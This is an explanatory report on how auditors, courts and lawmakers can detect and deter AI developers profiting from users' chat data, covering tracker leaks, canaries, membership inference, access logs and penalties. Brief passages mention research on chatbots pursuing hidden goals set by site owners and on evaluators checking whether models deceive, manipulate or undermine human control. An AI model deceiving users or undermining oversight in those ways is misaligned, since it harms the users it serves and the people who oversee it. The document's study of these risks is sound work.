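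A second study, *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027; first released October 2026), found more serious leaks. In May 2026, the researchers tested 25 general-purpose chatbots and 17 specialised ones. They asked each general-purpose chatbot about the weather and then, in a new chat, for a dentist, and switched between the two conversations. For the sites that leaked, they also used a modified browser that logged which code read which part of the page.

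Thirteen of the 25 general-purpose chatbots sent the conversation's title to a tracking company, and four sent the user's exact words. Eleven of those 13 also sent the user's email address to a tracker. At eight of them, the same company received both the email address and the conversation, so it could link the user's identity to what they had asked. Of the 17 specialised chatbots, eight leaked titles and five leaked exact prompts, including a test message in which the researchers posed as someone who felt anxious and was sleeping badly. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent Meta and ByteDance the title and the email address in the same request.

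The second study found more leaks partly because the researchers kept using the sites after sending a prompt. A chatbot often writes a title only after its first reply, and trackers may not pick it up until the user next opens that conversation. When Bekos and colleagues tested nine leaking sites one action at a time, six leaked as soon as the user sent a prompt, and all nine leaked when the user went back to an old chat.

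The first study found that ChatGPT's site sent out a conversation identifier but none of the content. The second found that the conversation's title went to Meta and the user's email address went to Google. This supports Couture's claim in the tracker lawsuit that Meta received titles, but not her claim that Google did too. OpenAI and xAI removed the trackers involved before the researchers finished their work. The researchers used default settings and accepted all cookies, so they didn't test whether private modes would have prevented the leaks.

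A browser recording shows only where data goes first. ChatGPT's site sent OpenAI's own servers data in a format used by Datadog, an outside monitoring company, and nobody watching the browser could tell whether OpenAI passed it on. Gemini and Meta AI contacted no third parties, but Google and Meta run two of the world's largest advertising businesses and don't need to send a conversation elsewhere to profit from it. This method is good at detecting disclosure, but it can miss a developer that profits from data it keeps, and it doesn't show what the developer earned.

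### Two hundred accounts with a debt

A paired-account test can detect some uses of information that never leaves the developer. Suppose an auditor suspects that an assistant uses old conversations about debt to choose ads. She sets up 400 accounts with the same plan, location and settings. On 200 of them, picked at random, she mentions owing $14,000 on credit cards, and on the other 200 she has a chat of the same length about gardening. A month later, she opens a new chat on all 400 and asks the same question about used vans. A loan ad appears on 60 of the accounts where she mentioned the debt (30%) and 36 of the others (18%).

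To see whether luck could explain the gap, she first works out the overall rate, which is 96 out of 400, or 24%. Then she calculates how much the gap would typically vary if the debt made no difference:

standard error = √(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.043

z = (0.30 − 0.18) ÷ 0.043 ≈ 2.8

The observed gap is 2.8 times the typical chance variation. A gap at least this big, in either direction, would occur by luck about once in 200 tests. The true effect could plausibly be from 4 to 20 percentage points.

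Random selection deals with most differences between the accounts, but the auditor can still introduce new ones. If she runs the debt accounts in the morning and the gardening accounts in the afternoon, some lenders may have spent their advertising budgets by then. She should run both groups at the same time and have someone who doesn't know which account is in which group record the ads. She should also count accounts rather than ads, because ten ads on one account all depend on the same history. The August audit of ChatGPT's ads drew thousands of ads from only 91 accounts.

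Testing many facts makes false alarms more likely. If the auditor tries 20 facts that have no effect, and accepts any result that luck would produce less than one time in 20, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A common correction is to divide the threshold by 20. She would then need a z of about 3.0, and the debt result would no longer be significant. The best response would be to repeat the debt test alone with 400 new accounts.

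Answers vary even when nobody is targeting anyone. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) examined 1,536 replies to shopping questions and found that the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request. Someone who asks once from each of two accounts could easily mistake this for personalisation. Tests through OpenAI's API may also reveal little about what ordinary users see, because the API and the ChatGPT website shared on average only 12% of the websites they showed as sources for the same questions.

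An auditor needs many more accounts to detect a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 18% to 21%, the auditor would need about 2,700 accounts in each group, and the developer might notice and block them. With a hundred million users, even a 3-point rise would mean three million more people seeing the ad.

Test accounts also tend to behave unlike real people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that accounts following fixed scripts can be too predictable, and proposes having AI agents run them. This should make the accounts more lifelike, but an agent playing someone in debt might also ask different questions afterwards, and those could affect the ads. Auditors can instead recruit real users, which *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, calls crowdsourcing. Real users have real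 histories, but they also differ from one another in many ways besides the one the auditor wants to test.

A positive result would show that the disclosed debt changed which ads people saw. If the developer charged for those ads and had no informed consent, that would be strong evidence that it broke the no-profit rule. It wouldn't establish a breach of the harm standard, which requires showing that someone got a worse loan.

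Ads hidden inside answers are harder to count. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained software to find them on about 45,000 answers from AI search tools, including about 14,000 into which language models had inserted ads. The researchers then rewrote the ads in other styles, as an advertiser might to avoid detection. Larger detectors that pick out the exact advertising phrase still worked well, but the small ones best suited to a phone or laptop did not.

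These detectors look for promotional wording, so they can't tell whether anyone paid. If a shop's assistant lists a sponsored fridge in neutral wording as one of three good options, the text may be identical to honest advice. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies this problem in customer-service chatbots, where the website's owner may have given the assistant a hidden goal and the auditor sees only the conversation. It introduces a controlled dataset covering 15 models to test how well an outsider can tell. Unlike the researchers, an auditor investigating a real shop can't check their conclusions against the assistant's actual goal.

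### A freezer code

A user can test whether a developer trains on conversations it promised not to use by planting a canary, a random text that nobody else would write. Suppose Ruth has switched training off. She draws a random number from 000 to 999, gets 483, and mentions in several chats that "the freezer code at Marlow Street is 483". When the developer releases its next model, a tester measures the probability the model assigns to that sentence with each of the 1,000 possible codes. If the model wasn't trained on Ruth's chats, 483 has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking highest.

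The random draw is what makes this convincing. A model might prefer 123 to 483 for reasons unrelated to Ruth, but if it learned nothing from her chats, her number is no more likely to come first than any other. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, give the general rule:

chance of a false accusation ≤ k ÷ N

N is the number of equally likely alternatives, and k is the lowest rank the tester will accept as proof. If Ruth decides beforehand to accept any place in the top five, the chance rises to one in 200. Researchers also express the rank as "exposure", which is log₂(N) minus log₂(rank). First place among 1,000 gives the maximum, about 10, as *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) explains.

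The tester should use a different account, because an assistant with memory could look up the code in Ruth's notes. Ruth also shouldn't rate any of the replies, since some companies may train on a whole conversation if the user rates a reply in it.

A developer could train on Ruth's chats without leaving any trace of the code:

- **Filtering.** A privacy filter might delete the code, and software that removes duplicates might discard the repeated sentence.
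- **Paraphrase.** If another model rewrites the chats before training, the new version might say only that the building has a locked freezer.
- **Limited access.** The full test needs the probabilities that the model assigns to all 1,000 sentences, and a chatbot normally shows only its answer. A tester could ask for the code instead. One correct guess would be just as unlikely by chance, but the model might refuse or say it doesn't know.
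- **Weak signals.** A few sentences among billions may move 483 from 600th place to 90th, which proves nothing alone.

Many weak results can add up to a strong one. Suppose 20 people each plant their own random code, and eight of the codes rank in the top tenth. Chance alone would put an average of two there, and the odds of eight or more are about one in 2,400. This calculation holds only if the draws are independent and the group reports all 20 results, including the failures.

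A good test would also include people who allowed training. If their codes leave a trace and the codes of people who refused do not, the setting probably works. If neither group's codes leave a trace, the test may be too weak to detect training, so the developer couldn't use it to show that it honored people's refusals.

### Was this letter in the training data?

Most users will wonder about training only after they have typed something sensitive. With membership inference, testers can try to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data without planting text in advance. They usually check whether the model predicts the text unexpectedly well.

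Ruth's demand letter is full of stock phrases, so a model might predict it well without having been trained on it. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these tests often flag texts that merely resemble something in the training data. It describes a court case in which an auditor accuses a company of training on sensitive data, and the company responds by showing how often the auditor's test wrongly flags similar data.

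Even a test that seems accurate can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose a developer trained on 1,000 of 10,000 chats. A test that correctly flags 5% of the chats used in training and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 50 correct accusations and 90 false ones. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore argued for judging these tests by how many training texts they catch when the false-alarm rate is very low, such as 0.1%. Most earlier tests did poorly by that measure, and the paper's own test caught ten times as many. But the strongest tests of this kind compare the suspect model with other models that the tester has trained. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points out that an auditor facing a single deployed model can't do this, and calls that the most realistic situation.

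Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that membership inference can't prove that a commercial model's developer used a given text. To calculate the false-alarm rate, a tester would need to know how the same model would behave if it hadn't been trained on the text. Outsiders don't know what else was in the training data, and retraining a large model without the text would cost far too much. Some researchers have instead compared the text with others written after the model's training ended. But newer letters mention newer prices and events, so the model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone.

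This seems right for a letter like Ruth's. Membership inference could help an investigator decide where to look, but it would be weak evidence in court. Zhang and colleagues consider three other kinds of proof sound: a canary, a hidden watermark that the owner adds to the data beforehand, and getting the model to reproduce a long passage. If Ruth had planned nothing in advance, she could try only the last, and models rarely reproduce a private letter. An inspector with access to the developer's training files could simply search them for the letter.

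### Who looked at the caterers' questions?

Outside tests reveal almost nothing about strategic use. An auditor could compare 400 accounts because she could give half of them a debt and use the rest as a control group. A product launch happens once and has no control group. If a developer starts selling meal plans to dialysis clinics, outsiders can see the product and perhaps guess why it exists, but they have no way to see what its managers read before approving it.

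Access logs can help if they record who opened which data, when, and for what stated purpose. If a product manager searched for caterers' chats about dialysis on November 3 and proposed a meal-planning tool on November 10, an investigator would have reason to ask whether the chats prompted the proposal. Similarly, to prove that Spagnuolo bet on unpublished search data, prosecutors have to show what he saw and when, and access logs are an obvious source of that evidence.

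A company might alter its own logs. To make that detectable, each entry can include a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone edits the previous entry. If the company gives the latest hash to an outsider every evening, it can't later rewrite an old entry without creating a mismatch. However, this doesn't prove that the log was complete in the first place. Logs are also less useful for pooled data. If 300 employees open the same weekly chart of popular topics, nobody can tell from the log which of them bought shares in a clinic chain.

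Internal auditors can compare the logs with product plans and the company's investments. They can also ask staff to report their personal trades, as many banks do. This lets them find patterns that no outsider could, but they work for the company that made the profit. An auditor who reports to the product manager's boss is unlikely to keep the job for long after stopping a popular product. Reporting to independent directors would help somewhat, though directors also want the company to make money.

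Employees sometimes tell the press instead. Cox used leaked internal documents and real prompts to report on the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations. The best example of a leak about strategic use comes from Amazon. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, based on documents and interviews with more than 20 former employees, that staff had used individual sellers' data to develop Amazon's own products, including its version of a car-boot organiser that a small company was selling successfully. Testing Amazon's website could not have revealed this use of the data. Amazon said such use would break its policies and opened an internal investigation.

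A leak requires someone who recognises that something is wrong and is willing to risk their career. An employee who sees a chart of rising interest in kidney diets might just think the company understands its market.

A lawsuit could uncover a violation because American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. But a user normally has to present a plausible claim first, and the best evidence for it may be in documents she can't yet see. Disclosure can also compromise other people's privacy. The publishers suing OpenAI sought 20 million chat logs, most of them presumably from users with no stake in the case. A court could limit the exposure by appointing a neutral expert to search the logs and report only what is relevant.

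### The evaluators already inside

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

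These evaluators have better access than anyone running test accounts, but they are there to study safety. METR assesses the risks of Anthropic's models. At OpenAI, evaluators study the models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals people intend), their safeguards and how the company monitors them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Those tests cover deception and manipulation, so Transluce might notice if they missed a model that steers people towards buying things. Nobody has asked these evaluators to check whether OpenAI trained on the chats of people who opted out, or to find out who opened the usage statistics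 before a product launch.

The access is also limited. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers.

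Commercial sensitivity is a reasonable concern in a report on research methods, but it would be a bigger obstacle in an audit of profits. Almost everything about how a company makes money from users is commercially sensitive, so a similar right to redact could remove most of the evidence. METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's own findings depended on it. An auditor of user information would need at least that right. Ideally, the company would also have to let the auditor publish plain answers to questions agreed in advance, such as whether any opted-out chats had entered the training files.

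### What secure hardware can prove

The methods described so far rely on finding evidence of misuse. Technical safeguards could instead show that the developer never had a usable copy of the information.

Ordinary encryption protects Ruth's messages from eavesdroppers but not from the developer, which holds the keys. A messaging service can use end-to-end encryption because it only has to deliver messages, but an assistant has to process a message to answer it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it requires too much extra computation to be practical for a large assistant.

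Secure hardware with attestation is more practical. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key tied to the chip. Ruth's phone checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program the developer has published. If they match, the phone encrypts her dialysis plan so that only that program can open it. In 2024, Apple announced a similar system called Private Cloud Compute, and it lets outside researchers inspect the software.

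If the published program answers Ruth, sends nothing to anyone else and then deletes her message, the developer has no copy to train on or show to a product manager. This would protect her against strategic use much better than any later investigation.

Attestation proves only which program ran, though. If the program also picks an ad and reports to the developer which one Ruth saw, the hash will still match. An ad for kidney-friendly recipes would reveal something about her question. The program might also contain a model trained to favour a sponsor, and an auditor couldn't detect that by reading the code. Publishing a hash of the model would show that everyone got the same one, but not whether it favours a sponsor.

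The hardware can fail too. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract secret keys and forge attestations. This is a problem for Ruth, who wants protection from the developer, because the developer or its cloud provider has that access. Secure hardware also prevents engineers from reading a failed conversation to repair the assistant unless the user sends them a copy, and it may make dangerous users harder for the company to detect.

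| Method | Violation it can detect | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Recording browser traffic | Sending conversations or identities to outside companies | Transfers between servers, and use by the developer itself |
| Paired-account test | Using a disclosed fact to choose ads or recommendations | Small effects, and uses that never reach the screen |
| Detecting ads in text | Promotional wording in an answer | Paid advice that reads like unpaid advice |
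| Canary | Training on chats the developer promised to exclude | Filtered or paraphrased text, and models that reveal too little |
| Membership inference | Possible training on a particular text | Similar texts cause false alarms that outsiders can't measure |
| Access logs and internal audit | Staff opening user information before a launch or trade | Missing entries, widely shared statistics and pressure from management |
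| Whistleblowers | Hidden practices, including strategic use | Practices that few people know about or that seem normal |
| Court disclosure | Any use that left records or witnesses | Claims that never get far enough to obtain the records |
| Embedded evaluators, with their 2026 remits | Unsafe models and weak safeguards | Profits from user information, and redacted evidence |
| Attested hardware | A program other than the published one handling the data | Disloyal behaviour by the published program, and physical attacks |

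## What do current laws forbid, and what would make a ban effective?

American law has no general rule against developers profiting from what their AI assistants learn about users, so proof that a developer had profited from Ruth's dialysis plan would not by itself show that the developer broke the law. American law mostly punishes companies that break their promises or cause harm, with stricter rules for a few sensitive uses. European law restricts the use of personal data even when the use harms nobody, but it doesn't entitle users to the developer's profit.

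### Broken promises in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2024 FTC staff warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their promises about customers' data, wherever they made them. A company that promised not to train on that data may not do so secretly, even through "workarounds". It also may not hide facts that would affect a customer's decision, or quietly rewrite its terms to allow a new use. The staff added that a provider can infer a business customer's size and growth from the customer's use of the model. They warned that taking commercially important information from such customers might be unfair competition.

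What current law forbids depends mostly on what the company promised. OpenAI tells consumers that it trains on their chats unless they opt out, so it breaks no promise by training on Ruth's. The FTC could instead call a practice unfair, but it would have to show a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. That test would be hard to apply to a purchase of shares in dialysis clinics.

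A company may break its own privacy promises without being fined. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, contrary to its privacy policy. National Law Review's *FTC Enforcement Alert* (2026) reports that OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai and that OkCupid set no limits on how the photos could be used. Fiduciaries who did this would have to hand over any resulting gain on their investment. The FTC opened an investigation in 2019 and settled in March 2026. OkCupid and its affiliate admitted no wrongdoing and agreed not to misrepresent their privacy practices. They paid no fine because the FTC can't impose one for this type of violation, according to Global Dating Insights. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that, unlike many earlier settlements, this one didn't require a compliance programme.

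For decades the FTC used its power to seek court injunctions to recover wrongdoers' gains. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v FTC* (2021). The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* against OkCupid relies on the same power, which no longer lets the agency recover a company's gains.

Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* describes an FTC inquiry into how chatbot companies monetise engagement and use information from conversations. The agency's October 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned safety incidents instead, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

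State attorneys general can enforce similar laws, and in November, 42 of them intervened in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a chatbot company. The company planned to auction the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, although it had told users it wouldn't sell their personal information. Some users had confided in characters posing as therapists or physicians. The proposed terms didn't limit what the buyer could do with the data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). In early December, Character.AI announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval, and said it would leave out accounts of users under 18.

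### Therapy chatbots in Utah

A 2025 Utah law comes closer to a no-profit rule, but only for mental-health chatbots. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, it covers chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy. Whether it covers a general assistant would depend on how people see that assistant.

Utah Code's *Protection of personal information* (2026) bars companies that offer mental health chatbots from selling users' messages or sharing them with outsiders, with some exceptions. Wilson Sonsini's *Utah Enacts Mental Health Chatbot Law* (2025) explains that the companies must label ads and name the sponsor, and may not target ads using anything the user typed. They also can't use a message to decide whether to show an ad. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, according to Alston & Bird, and nobody has to prove that a user lost anything. But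 these restrictions don't stop a company from training on the chats or using them to plan a new product.

### Purpose and permission in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a lawful basis for every use of personal data. Possible bases include consent and a "legitimate interest", such as improving a product, that the person's own interests don't outweigh. The company must also collect data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. If Ruth lived in Lyon and pasted in her plan to get comments on it, the developer would struggle to justify using it to design a rival service, even if she lost no customers.

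Information about health, religion, politics and sexuality has stronger protection, and companies usually need explicit consent to use it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rule applies to the whole set. Many conversations with assistants mix the two this way. In a 2024 case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the court also ruled that Meta couldn't use all the data it held about someone for ads without limiting it by age and type. This ruling would be a problem for an ad system that searched years of chats.

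The GDPR is still weaker than the no-profit rule in some ways. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that a legitimate interest can sometimes justify training a model, so a developer may not need consent. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar principle to the GDPR. The regulation also treats compiling statistics as compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, and it doesn't cover anonymous data. A developer could therefore probably count caterers' questions about kidney diets and buy shares based on the total.

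Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, without showing that anyone was harmed, but a user who sues for compensation must prove damage.

### Three American proposals

*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King published in August 2026, argues that existing laws miss the typical harm from a disloyal AI agent. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies systems by their intended use, so it may not catch an agent that favours sellers who pay commission. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect.

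They want Congress to make developers and deployers of AI agents fiduciaries, with four obligations:

- to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- not to steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that "materially undermine the user's interests";
- to get informed consent before using data for anything except carrying out the user's instructions, including advertising, training, sale and their own commercial benefit;
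- to get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

The rule on steering is a harm standard, since an agent could still choose a partner's hotel if it was as good and as cheap as the others. The rule on data is close to the no-profit rule. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite the rule for lawyers who trade on a client's information, and neither that rule nor theirs requires harm. They would apply theirs to a company that gathers competitive intelligence from its shopping agent's purchases, but they don't propose giving users the profit. The duty they propose also covers only tasks that a user has delegated to an agent, starting with fields such as health care and finance, so it wouldn't protect a plan that Ruth pasted into an ordinary chat.

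U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on July 21, and it is before the Senate Commerce Committee. It would let people appoint AI agents to act for them on platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Warner's June discussion draft would bar an agent from managing a user's affairs in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". This is another harm standard, and a court would presumably apply it to benefits for the company that provides the agent.

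A separate clause in the draft is stricter than the no-profit rule. It forbids using or keeping users' data for advertising, profiling, sale "or any other secondary commercial purpose", and users can't waive it. Even if Ruth understood the ads and wanted them, the provider couldn't use her agent's data to choose them. Because users can't waive the clause, it avoids arguments over whether they really consented, but it also rules out ad-targeting deals that some would happily accept. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the introduced bill keeps these duties, and the firm expects them to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees.

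Senator Ed Markey's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) would cover ordinary chatbots, but only for users the company knows, or should know, are under 18. It would ban advertising to them, profiling them and training on their data, except to find and fix risks of harm. A company could use what they type only to answer them or to deal with such risks. It also couldn't have a chatbot recommend a product if a financial connection with the seller materially affected the recommendation, which resembles the no-conflict rule. A parent could let the chatbot remember a conversation for longer, but couldn't consent to ads or training.

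The Senate Commerce Committee approved Markey's bill on August 5. The vote was unanimous, according to the Office of Senator Markey's *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act*. But EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee removed users' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the FTC and the states.

| Rule | Does someone have to lose? | Can the user consent to the gain? |
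|---|---|---|
| FTC ban on deceptive practices | No, but the company must have misled people | Yes, if the company is open about the use |
| FTC ban on unfair practices | Yes, or be likely to | Often, because an avoidable injury doesn't count |
| GDPR | No for a fine, yes for compensation | Yes, and some uses don't need consent |
| Utah's limits on targeted ads in therapy chatbots | No | No |
| Stanford proposal on steering | Yes | Unclear |
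| Stanford proposal on data | No | Yes, if informed |
| Warner bill on self-dealing | Yes | No |
| Warner bill on secondary uses of data | No | No |
| Markey bill on minors' data | No | No |

### What a penalty has to cost

Suppose a developer makes $2 million by trading on the caterers' questions, and has a 10% chance of getting caught. If G is the gain, p is the chance of getting caught, and F is what the developer then pays, its expected gain is:

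G − p × F

Disgorgement takes away only the profit, so F equals G. The developer's expected gain is then (1 − p)G, or $1.8 million, so breaking the rule is still profitable on average. To reduce the expected gain to zero, F must be G ÷ p, which here is $20 million, the $2 million profit plus an $18 million penalty.

Compensation for users' losses often deters even less. In the share trade, the caterers lost nothing, so the developer would pay them nothing. Or suppose an AI agent steers a million people to slightly overpriced fridges. Each buyer loses $15 and the developer earns a $20 commission on each sale, or $20 million in total. If the scheme is discovered and 1% of the buyers claim, the developer pays $150,000. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected payment is $15,000, and the developer keeps 99.9% of its gain on average. A class action covering every buyer would raise the payment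 to $15 million, which is still less than the developer made. Genasci Smith and colleagues also conclude that private lawsuits deter little, because users can't see most breaches and usually lose little from each one.

The comparison can change when users lose a lot. The loan ad earned the developer $4 and cost Ruth $1,000 in extra interest. If every victim recovered the loss, a 10% chance of paying $1,000 would mean an expected cost of $100 per user, and the ad would lose money. But if only 1% of the victims claimed, the expected cost would fall to $1 per user, and the ad would be profitable again.

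Nobody knows the real value of p. It is probably well above 10% for a tracker that any researcher can record, and well below 10% for a trade based on an internal chart. It also grows with time, so a practice with a 10% chance of discovery each year has a 41% chance within five years. The developer would then need to pay about 2.4 times its gain, rather than ten times. Lost customers and legal fees add to the deterrent, while delay weakens it. If money earns 5% a year, repaying a dollar after 12 years without interest costs the developer only 56 cents, valued in the year it made the profit.

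Lawmakers can also raise p, the chance of detection. If whistleblower protection doubled it to 20%, the payment needed to deter the share-trading in our example would fall from $20 million to $10 million. Markey's bill includes such protection, and Warner's draft would require agents to keep records of their actions and give users access to those records.

Warner's draft would also have the FTC count each affected user as a separate violation. At the FTC's 2025 maximum of $53,088 per rule violation, the penalty for 400 affected caterers could reach about $21 million, just over the $20 million needed to deter the developer. In Utah, if each targeted ad counted as a violation and earned $4, a $2,500 fine would be enough to deter the developer unless its chance of paying the fine was below one in 625.

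But those are maximum penalties, and a regulator may settle for far less. Multiplying the gain by ten would also be harsh on a developer whose privacy filter failed by accident. It makes more sense to reserve the multiple for violations the developer concealed, because concealment makes p low.

### Putting a price on data inside a model

Disgorgement also requires calculating the gain. A commission appears on an invoice, but the gain from Ruth's letter is hard to isolate, because the model mixes it with billions of other texts and its income also depends on engineers, computers and marketing. Sales figures can mislead too. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, report that Walmart customers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't, but some may have used Sparky because they were already planning a large order.

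An investigator could train two small models, one with the users' chats and one without, and compare them. This would give some idea of how much the chats improved the model, but not how many subscriptions the developer sold because of the improvement. American restitution law requires claimants to offer only a reasonable approximation of the profit, and courts resolve any remaining uncertainty against the wrongdoer. A developer that kept poor records of its training data might therefore have to pay more.

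Another option is to make the developer delete the model. The FTC has required this of several companies that obtained data unlawfully. After the OkCupid settlement, Clarifai certified that it had deleted the photos and the models it trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America warned the judge in the Character.AI case that advertising companies could exploit the chats, and also raised model deletion.

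Deleting a model takes away its future earnings without anyone having to calculate them, but the developer keeps what the model has already earned. As a penalty, deletion can also be far too light or too heavy. A developer loses almost nothing by deleting an obsolete model, whereas deleting its main one could cost billions and cut off hundreds of millions of users because of a small part of the training data. If the developer has already used the deleted model to write training examples for a new one, it also keeps some of the benefit.

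Under a royalty, the developer would keep the model and pay for the data. If a court decided that the chats accounted for 1% of a model's $5 billion in yearly revenue, the developer would owe $50 million a year. Users could keep the assistant, but the deterrent would be weak. If the royalty equaled what permission would have cost, a developer with a 10% chance of getting caught would expect to pay a tenth as much by not asking. A royalty would also force a sale on people who would never have agreed to training, and pay them a few cents each.

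Fixed penalties avoid the tracing problem because the developer pays a set amount for each user or violation, but the amount is hard to choose. Couture is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI. For 100 million users that would come to $1 trillion, roughly what the company is worth, and few judges would order it. But a modest penalty may not work either. If secret training earned $10 per user from a billion users, the formula with p at 10% would require a penalty of $100 per user, or $100 billion. The GDPR's limit for a company with $40 billion in revenue is $1.6 billion. Raising a penalty beyond what the developer could pay would add no deterrent.

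### Removing the opportunity

Structural safeguards try to prevent the profit from arising, so they depend less on catching anyone. Each has costs, and some of them fall on users:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating the assistant from other businesses | Advertising, investment or rival-product teams using its data | Lost income and less useful products | Training on chats |
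| An ad-free plan | Ads for people who choose it | Someone has to replace the ad income | Training and strategic use |
| Short retention | Reuse of old chats, or their sale in bankruptcy | Less memory and less evidence | Any use before deletion |
| Local processing | The developer receiving the conversation | Weaker models and more expensive devices | Bias built into the model |

The strictest separation would bar any company that runs an assistant from selling ads, investing in its customers' industries or competing with its customers. OpenAI would have lost about $1 billion a year in ad revenue at its August rate. Google and Meta would have to split their assistants from the businesses that fund them. Customers would also lose if a developer could have sold them a better tool for legal work at a lower price. A milder rule would let one company own both businesses but require it to keep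 their staff and data separate, as Amazon promised to do with its sellers' data. That costs less, but someone has to check that the separation works.

An ad-free plan costs a developer more than the average ad income per user suggests, because the people who would pay for it are often the ones advertisers value most. If they all switched to it, ads shown to the remaining users would bring in less money to support the free service. The plan would also have to do more than remove ads to satisfy the no-profit rule, since OpenAI trains on the chats of its ad-free Plus subscribers by default.

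Short retention would have helped Character.AI's users, because a bankrupt company can't auction chats it has deleted. Under a related limit for minors in Markey's bill, a chatbot could personalise its answers using only the current session, which would end after 12 hours without a message or three days in total, unless a parent extended it to at most 30 days. An adult with a long illness might find such a limit very annoying, because she would have to explain her history again each week. Deletion can also destroy evidence of a violation, though a developer could reduce that problem by keeping a record of who opened the chats and why after deleting them.

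With local processing, the model runs on the user's device. A model's size is measured in parameters, the numbers it learns in training. A common compressed format uses half a byte per parameter, so 8 billion parameters take about 4 gigabytes, which a good phone can hold. A trillion would take 500 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. Ruth could therefore keep her dialysis plan to herself, but the smaller model might give her worse advice about it. The developer would also no longer be able to notice a user in danger.

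The best way to enforce a ban depends partly on how easily outsiders can detect violations. A large fine for each affected user could work well for targeted ads, which auditors can test for. For share purchases based on users' questions, keeping the people who make investments away from the data would be more effective, and users would lose almost nothing.
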